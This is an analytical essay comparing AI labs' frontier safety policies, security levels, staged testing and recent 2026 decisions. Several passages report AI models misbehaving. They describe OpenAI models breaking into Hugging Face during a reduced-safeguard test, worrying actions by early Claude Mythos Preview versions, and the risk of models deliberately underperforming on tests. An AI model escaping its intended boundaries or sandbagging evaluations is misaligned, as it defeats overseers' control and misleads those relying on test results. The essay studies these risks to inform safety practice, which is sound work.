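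Anthropic has also dropped the fourfold testing rule. It now promises to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Outsiders might therefore wait weeks for an explanation of a jump in an internal model's capability, although Anthropic could act sooner.

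In its explanation of the change, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around the old thresholds. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

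When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it adopted the safeguards anyway. But it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. A threshold can therefore help a company decide when to be careful without giving others a strong reason to act.

### The argument against pausing alone

The 2026 policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help develop new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-funded groups could steal or misuse the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use.

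Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the world could end up less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

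Whether one lab's pause reduces risk depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful lab's next model would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and a pause would remove that point. If a careless rival takes the lead and adds 2 points, overall risk rises by 1 point. If the rival's progress barely changes and adds only half a point, overall risk falls by half a point. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company that wants to keep up with its competitors has an incentive to expect it to be large.

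In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic measured the danger from its models against a world without other advanced AI. It wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. It added this rule to avoid a "race to the bottom".

But the older promises had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless "bad actor" was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

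Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been costly, so it would have shown outsiders that the company took the danger seriously. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They argue that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

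They nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would break. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The new reports reduce that pressure, but Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

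### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the 2026 policy describes two situations in which Anthropic commits to delay development and release as needed. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the threshold for automated research.

In one case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. For as long as it believes it has a significant lead, it will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it continues. In the other case, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is about to can make strong safety arguments. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

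Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that is a statement of intent, with little that outsiders can check.

A sudden jump in capability could trigger the first commitment, because a lab that has just made one may well be ahead. Anthropic would still need clear evidence about its rivals, which might have unreleased models of their own. A jump in skill at making weapons would not trigger it unless the model also reached the threshold for automated research.

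### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

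OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and security controls while it develops one. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI hasn't described those Critical safeguards in its framework, and promises to "halt further development" until it has. This is a clearer promise to stop than any in Anthropic's current policy, although OpenAI could satisfy this clause by specifying the safeguards.

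OpenAI's framework has no fixed testing interval or numerical safety margin. OpenAI chooses in advance the automated test scores that would suggest a model may have reached a capability level, which it calls indicative thresholds. A group of company leaders then weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model may be hiding its abilities, testers have to overcome the concealment or assume a cautious upper bound on those abilities.

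Forecasts matter more in OpenAI's policy than in Anthropic's policies. OpenAI will start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. If its forecasts suggest severe risk during development, it will choose a checkpoint to test before the model is finished. It also requires additional safeguards for models that have reached Critical or "are forecasted to reach" it.

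None of these phrases comes with a number. The higher of the imaginary lab's two estimates is 20 percent, which is not "likely" in ordinary English, so a lab could read the rule as giving it no reason to start early even if everyone accepted that estimate. But 20 percent is far above the imaginary lab's break-even probability of 1 percent for a $10 billion loss. A lab that waits until a crossing is more likely than not will start too late whenever the possible harm is much larger than the cost of the safeguard.

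OpenAI's policy also lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2026 policy takes the opposite approach, starting with weaker promises than OpenAI's and adding to them in certain situations.

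In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in a model called Astra. "Cannot rule out" is closer to the burden of proof in Anthropic's 2025 policy than to a forecast that the model would probably reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In 2025, the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it was still promising the update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

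### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from AI research and misaligned models. Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and, for each one, defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant harm that a less capable model might cause. So far it has defined them for weapons and for AI research and misalignment.

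Google's safety margin is an "alert threshold" that draws on test results and expert judgement. Google sets it to trigger if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so someone has to forecast how far a model could progress between assessments. If progress is so fast that the margin looks too small, Google can test more often or move the threshold. This is more flexible than a fixed sixfold margin, but outsiders can't check whether the margin is big enough.

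Google does a full assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it externally. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has gained meaningful new abilities, and repeats the assessment if the change could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. It may also run its early-warning tests more often.

Google does not promise to halt development when a model reaches a critical level. For misuse, it requires safeguards on the model's use only before external release, not before internal use or further training. It requires adequate security for the model's weights to continue development, but it can meet this requirement by matching the security of similar models. If every company relied on that comparison, weak security across the industry would look adequate.

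Like Anthropic, Google argues that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them. When judging the risk of a release, Google also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that a dangerous model adds less risk if people can already get a similar one with few protections.

### Acting before the dangerous ability

A lab that needs months to build a safeguard could use an earlier, less dangerous ability as its trigger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did this for automated AI research. Its checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. When a model reached that checkpoint, Anthropic would begin testing for the more dangerous ability, and it aimed to have stronger security ready or nearly ready by then.

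An early trigger like this is useful only if the abilities arrive in the expected order and far enough apart. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every six months, going from two-hour to eight-hour tasks takes a year, but it takes only six months if the length doubles every three. A checkpoint chosen when progress was slow may therefore leave too little time if progress speeds up.

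Labs can also use a quick, simple test to decide whether to run a much more demanding one. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed testers to start with a multiple-choice exam and run a thorough assessment only if the model did well. OpenAI similarly pairs its automated tests with deeper studies. The simple test should rarely miss a dangerous model, even if it raises many false alarms, since the harder test can correct those.

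The harder test may be slow or its result unclear, as Anthropic found in biology, so a lab that adopts tripwires has to decide in advance what to do while it waits. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

Companies also look for early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, because this could shorten the warning for every other danger. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving each of the company's researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI wants to have made major progress on security and safety research by then, to be ready for the Critical level.

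A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it helps produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, perhaps four weeks. OpenAI calls the second sign a "lagging indicator". After three months at that pace, a lab would already have gained three generations of models, so it could hardly rely on that sign as its only warning.

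Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is lower in one respect, because doubling the pace of progress is enough to meet it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods normally each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. A sixfold margin would last about ten months at the normal pace and about five at the doubled pace.

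The company must also find it plausible that AI caused much of the doubling. If Anthropic is right that people made the key advances, the faster progress at Claude Mythos Preview would not have counted. This condition keeps an ordinary research breakthrough from triggering the threshold, but a dispute about causes could delay the response. The policy allows Anthropic to act when it expects a doubling, before observing one. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

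### Legal duties

Governments have begun to require policies of this kind. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice for the EU AI Act all call for developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 leaves the most important choices to the companies. It requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic abilities, and to comply with the framework it publishes. It does not set the thresholds, require a safety margin of a particular size, or require a forecast of when a model will reach the thresholds. New York's law is similar.

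The EU Code goes further for the companies that sign it. They generally have to define measurable levels of risk based on a model's abilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing, although the Code gives no figure for its size. They also have to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest level reached so far, and may give this as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The imaginary lab's disagreement would therefore have to appear in its framework in some form, but the Code does not tie safeguards to particular probabilities.

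The legal documents are partly separate from the voluntary policies. Anthropic has its own compliance framework for these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The two can define catastrophic risk differently, and only the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the compute thresholds in the law. A reader who wants to know whether a company has broken the law needs to check its legal framework, not its voluntary policy.

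### Policies without a number

All the policies leave some room for judgements about probability, but none gives a percentage at which the company must act.

| Policy | What triggers action | Promise to stop or delay training | Role of the probability of crossing a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A test result within the intended sixfold margin | Pause until the required security is ready | A forecast informs executives and the board |
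| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Failure to show that the model is safely below a threshold | No equal or stronger model until security is ready | The crossing must be "unlikely" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A judgement that a model has reached a threshold | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | An expected doubling of AI progress can count |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Test scores, followed by a judgement | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Work on safeguards starts if a crossing "appears likely" |
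| Google, version 3.1 | An alert threshold below the critical level | Further development requires adequate security | The alert allows for progress before the next assessment |

*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggests defining safety levels by the yearly probability of harm before any safeguards. The threshold for Level 3 would be a hundred times lower than the one for Level 4. If a company chose one in 10,000 per year for Level 4, Level 3 would start at one in a million.

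Suppose the imaginary lab applies this rule to its planned model and believes that, without safeguards, a jump would bring a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Staff who put the chance of a jump at 20 percent would calculate an annual risk of one in 5,000 and ask for Level 4 protection. Those who put it at 1 percent would get one in 100,000 and ask for Level 3. They would still disagree about the more expensive Level 4 safeguards, but both groups would want the lab to start on Level 3 before training.

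## Security and deployment steps prepared in advance

A lab can keep a promise to protect a dangerous model only if the safeguards are ready by the time the model exists. Some safeguards take an afternoon to set up, while others require new buildings and new kinds of computer chip. They also differ in cost and in whether the lab can undo them if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared.

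### Why weight security comes first

A lab can restrict or withdraw a released model, but it can't recall stolen weights. Suppose a spy copies a checkpoint in March, and in April the lab discovers that the model can help people make weapons. The lab needed better security in March, before it knew about this ability, because improvements made in April protect only its own copy.

A lab can often set access limits after testing a model, but it has to decide how well to protect the model's weights before testing, by guessing what the tests will show. The probability of a sudden jump in capability therefore matters much more for weight security than for access limits.

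Access limits need some preparation too. A lab with no filters and no way to check its customers can only leave a model fully available or switch it off.

### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND (2024) consulted more than 30 experts and described five levels of protection for model weights, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should usually stop, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are a separate scale.

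| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products, a second login step |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
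| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network |

The imaginary lab worries that a stolen model will help a novice make a biological weapon. SL2 would leave the model exposed to theft by the lab's own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

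RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights and warns that strong protection against one kind of theft doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A lab that pays for half the measures in a security level may therefore remove much less than half the risk. In the break-even rule, r (the share of the loss that a safeguard removes) could stay low until the lab closes the last gaps.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a hardware limit on outgoing data can make theft very slow. Copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of the experts thought such a limit would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it would severely harm that work without doing much good.

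Secret training methods are much harder to protect than model weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a person can pass on some of them in a brief conversation. If a jump in capability comes from a simple new method, a rival with enough computing power could steal the idea and train its own model, no matter how well the lab guards its weights.

RAND's experts also disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are a good guide to which measures to consider, but they don't show how often an attack would succeed.

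### How long the higher levels take

RAND gives no timetable for each level. It said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the work could take years. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, since labs don't publish their levels.

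*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, concentrates on the slowest steps. It is meant to keep out attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A lab would need buildings with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. It would also need chips that keep the model's weights encrypted until they reach the processor. Chipmakers need years to develop these features, so the lab has to approach them while they are still designing the chips. Staff would have to pass deep background checks and work in pairs near the most sensitive machines.

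The task force behind the draft wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Assuming the 0.5 percent monthly chance of a jump used earlier, a lab that starts from nothing and takes three years has a 16.5 percent chance that a jump will happen before it finishes. If the lab has already done the slow parts and has only six months of work left, the chance is 3 percent.

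Preparing the slow parts also lets a lab postpone the most disruptive ones. An SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, and Thiergart was unsure whether a lab could still serve customers from it. Strict secrecy between teams would slow research. Training across distant sites might become impossible, because the lab would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to need SL5 mainly when AI is close to doing AI research by itself. By then, much of a model's value would come from internal use, so the lab would lose relatively less by isolating it from customers.

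Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and wants the US government to own them. Suppose one costs $20 billion and halves the loss from a jump. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the facility breaks even when the probability of a jump is 4 percent, which is between the estimates of the imaginary lab's two camps. If the loss would be $10 billion, the facility would save at most $5 billion, so no probability would justify building it.

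Nevo also suggests first building small prototypes that could run frontier models but not pretrain them. These could serve as "emergency" shelters for models that turn out after training to need more protection. After a surprise, the lab could move one dangerous model without rebuilding all its data centres, though this would not help if someone had already copied the weights.

### What companies have committed to

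OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company never releases it. That is the right time to require them, but the rule can't shorten the time it takes to put them in place. If a model jumps to the Critical level while the lab's security is still at SL3, the lab can halt development, but the weights it already has will be protected only at SL3.

Companies have set low security targets for less extreme capability thresholds. Nevo reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may do more than they promise, and Google has since revised its policy. But a plan for SL2 would not protect against the criminal groups and insiders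 who might want such a model.

Anthropic recently postponed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to do more security work first. The imaginary lab's security team is asking for much the same thing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number suggests there was plenty to fix, though it doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

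### Starting with the most restricted tests

Testing can be dangerous if a model has made a sudden jump in capability. Thorough tests may let the model run programs or write long texts for people to read. An unexpectedly capable model with bad goals could use those opportunities to do harm before anyone has looked at its scores. This concern has some precedent, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

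As a precaution, a lab can begin with tests that give the model almost no freedom. The first might be 100 hard multiple-choice questions, with software that restricts the model's output to A, B, C or D. A model that guesses will get about 25 right and almost never more than 40, so a large jump would stand out. Yet all 100 answers contain only 200 bits of information, as much as 25 characters of plain text. If the score is alarming, the lab stops testing. If it is unremarkable, the lab moves on to short written answers and later to tests with tools.

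Adding more stages to a testing programme that is already short of time would take little extra work at present. Labs already have tests of most of these kinds, so they mainly need to arrange them in sequence and set up alerts for high scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a similar sequence, which developers use partly to save money. They first compare a new model's scores with those of an earlier model they considered safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for specific skills that an attacker would need, and then may simulate a large part of an attack with human volunteers.

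The objection will become stronger if labs need stricter containment, such as isolated computers, constant monitoring and very little human contact with the model. These measures could all be expensive, and a lab would have to use them for every new model to catch the rare one that had jumped in dangerous capability.

Restricted tests can also miss a jump, because a model may deliberately give wrong answers. An extremely capable model might be dangerous even under tight restrictions. A low score therefore justifies going on to the next test, but not skipping it.

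### Widening access in stages

A lab can also widen access in stages once testing is over, for example from a small internal team to all staff, then to vetted customers and finally to the public. At each stage, it can look for problems before more people are exposed to them. Anthropic took a short step of this kind when it held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use.

Few safeguards offer as much protection for as little preparation as restricting a model to vetted customers. Anterola and colleagues calculated that restricting a model like Mythos Preview this way would cut the cybercrime harm it adds from $67.9 billion a year to $0.32 billion. They assumed the multipliers behind those figures, but even if the harm from vetted customers were ten times as high, the restriction would prevent about 95 percent of the total.

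Labs can reverse any of these stages, but not the release of open weights. When a lab holds back a model, customers lose its benefits and the lab loses sales. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

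Staged access does little to prevent theft, and its first stages may include the most dangerous use. A small internal team could use a new model for AI research, which might help produce the next jump in capability.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that labs should slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". If models improve more slowly, a jump in dangerous capability is less likely to arrive during the months or years it takes to build a safeguard.

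Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to improve later models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the suggested wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment.

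If a lab finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and waits 14 days before using each one, each model can still work on its successor for 106 days. A 60-day wait leaves 60 days, and a 90-day wait leaves 30. The same wait is more restrictive when progress is faster. If the lab finishes a model every 60 days, a 60-day wait prevents each model from helping with its immediate successor.

Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain before two milestones.

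| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, by contrast, a single six-week delay to pretraining, like Anthropic's, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All these numbers are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only significant improvements, so a company could make much of its progress in steps too small to count.

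Even 14 days would give testers time to examine a surprising model before it influenced the next one. But that is far too short to build strong security for the model's weights, which would be worth stealing throughout the wait. Lifland supports the proposal but considers it much too weak, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might take the lead.

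### Public release during the wait

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require labs to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. Labs could still take as long as they needed to add safeguards before release. They could make the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that rivals couldn't use it to catch up during the wait.

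Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without the amendment. A public release requires filters, legal work and training on everyday tasks, none of which helps a lab build its next model. A leading lab might therefore stop releasing its best models, leaving governments and the public unaware of what AI could do. With the amendment, millions of people would see a jump in capability before it led to another.

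Some people think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a lab has even less reason to trust those models to build their successors, and compares doing so to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. On this view, the problems a lab must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before automating its research.

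That argument is convincing for models that might pursue goals of their own, but weaker for misuse. A lab may trust 50 of its researchers not to make a biological weapon without being able to trust 50 million strangers, so a model could be reasonably safe for those researchers but unsafe for the public. The amendment would also reward a lab for releasing a model as early as possible, since the 90 days start only at release. If the model had an undiscovered ability to help with weapons, the public might find it before the lab did.

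If the lab does discover a jump and the model is too dangerous to release, the amendment would also bar the lab from using it to build a successor. This would stop the cycle without anyone having to estimate the chance of another jump.

### What to do at 1 percent and at 20 percent

The table sorts these steps for the imaginary lab. The lead times and the last column are rough judgements, based on the assumptions that SL3 costs the lab $50 million and that each security programme halves the loss.

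| Step | Lead time | Main cost | Can the lab undo it? | Chance of a jump that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the most restricted tests first | Days | Staff time | Yes | Any plausible chance |
| Prepare to cut off access | Days or weeks | Staff time | Yes | Any plausible chance |
| Give access in stages | Weeks, if filters and customer checks exist | Delayed sales | Yes | Any plausible chance; test results can set the pace |
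| Reach SL3 | Months or longer | Money and inconvenience | Mostly | 1 percent for a $10 billion loss |
| Prepare the slow parts of SL5 | Years | Money for designs, sites and chips | Partly | Low, if the loss could be enormous |
| Build a full SL5 facility | Years | Tens of billions of dollars | No | About 4 percent for a $1 trillion loss |
| Wait 14 days before using a model for AI research | None | Slightly slower research | Yes | Low |
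| Wait 60 to 90 days | None | Possible loss of the lead | Yes | Higher, unless rivals wait too |
| Cancel the training run | None | The benefits of the new model | Yes, by training later | High, unless the possible loss is extreme |

Both camps at the lab could approve the first three steps today. Staff who estimate 1 percent would break even on SL3 if the loss were $10 billion, and a slightly larger loss would persuade them. They would still refuse to pay for a full SL5 facility, which colleagues who estimate 20 percent would want if the loss could reach $1 trillion. The two camps might agree to pay for designs and early talks with chipmakers, because these take the longest and cost much less than the building.

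## What labs did when a threshold or a surprise arrived

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times faced the same kind of decision as the imaginary lab. Sometimes a model approached a threshold the company had written down in advance. At other times a model did something nobody had planned for, and the company had to work out a response that wasn't in its policy.

### Early precautions against biological weapons

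When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for the first time. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explained that the company could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models. Under version 2.2 of its policy, being unable to do so for Opus 4 was enough to call for the stronger safeguards.

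Anthropic added filters against a narrow class of questions about such weapons. It protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. It called the decision provisional, so it could relax the safeguards if later tests showed they weren't needed.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and use other software to carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, so it needed safeguards before release. OpenAI had begun preparing early because it expected to reach this threshold. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, the company described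 how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls.

Each company asked whether it could rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, and neither based its decision on a published probability. A lab can often answer that question without settling whether the chance is 1 percent or 20 percent, because even a 1 percent chance of a weapon that kills thousands hardly counts as ruled out. But both companies were still able to release and sell their models with the safeguards in place, so these two decisions are weak evidence about what either would do if caution meant giving up a release.

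### A leap outside the written thresholds

Anthropic faced a harder choice with Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose capabilities departed from the company's trend line. Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems, so it held the 24-hour review before wide internal use. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

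In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It gave access to a few partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

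That policy required Anthropic to explain how the new model changed its latest risk assessment. The company did so and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It also judged that the model had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Under version 2.2, growing doubt could have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards, but this time Anthropic responded by promising to keep monitoring.

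In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) was alarmed that Anthropic's policy had missed the danger from hacking, especially since the company already knew about the model when it issued the policy's new version in February. Mowshowitz was also somewhat reassured that Anthropic had held the model back without a rule requiring it. In Mowshowitz's view, everything depends on trust, because a company with good judgement will act sensibly with or without a rule, and a company without it will find a way around its policy.

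OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, a much earlier and weaker model than Mythos Preview, out of general caution about how people might use it. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had much better grounds for caution in 2026, because it could point to specific flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A test result led Anthropic to restrict the release, even though it had no written threshold for that test.

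Anthropic's decision to hold a review before internal use is more relevant to a lab worried about jumps, because Anthropic made it on an informal forecast, before it had most of the results. The review took only a day, but it evidently didn't catch everything. The system card describes problems in Anthropic's safety processes that the company found only after it had used the model internally, and some worrying actions by early versions of the model. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who worked on the system card, said it was partly meant to convey that the industry's safety processes in 2026 were not a promising basis for handling superintelligence.

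The biology results show how much judgement remained even where the policy did have a threshold. In one trial, people wrote laboratory plans and reviewers counted the critical errors. There were about ten errors per plan without a model, five with an earlier Opus model and four with Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz estimated that with an average of four errors, about 2 percent of plans would contain none. If errors are independent and m is their average number, the formula is:

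P(no errors) = e^(−m)

This gives a 0.7 percent chance of a flawless plan when the average is five errors and 1.8 percent when it is four, so averaging one fewer error more than doubles the chance. These figures are rough because real errors are probably not independent. Still, Anthropic could reasonably describe the two models as similar while someone worried about repeated attempts saw a meaningful difference.

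### OpenAI slows down in August

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. The remaining controls did not keep them within their intended boundaries.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards it used for released products at the time and believes they would have prevented the break-in. It already had effective safeguards but had left them out of the original tests, so lead time wasn't the obstacle. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had tools.

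Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let work resume case by case under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Separately, OpenAI reported in July that, after other incidents, it had paused internal deployment of a model designed to work for long periods.

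On the evening of 6 August, after several days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told the US government it planned to delay the release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing progress on its own model because of hacking. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, which is different from slowing progress on a model.

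OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while the company used smaller runs to test the models' behavior and the safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its own post, OpenAI named the break-in as one of two developments behind the slowdown, and in its September account it described the two-week pause as following the break-in. Most likely, the break-in prompted the two-week pause, and the Astra result led to the extra restrictions on that model.

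OpenAI says the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model use it monitors. At that rate, a lab that spends $100 million running models in training and tests would pay another $20 million to monitor them. Automated investigators are meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the staff on call are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic's 2025 policy also called for caution when doubt remained, but over months rather than minutes.

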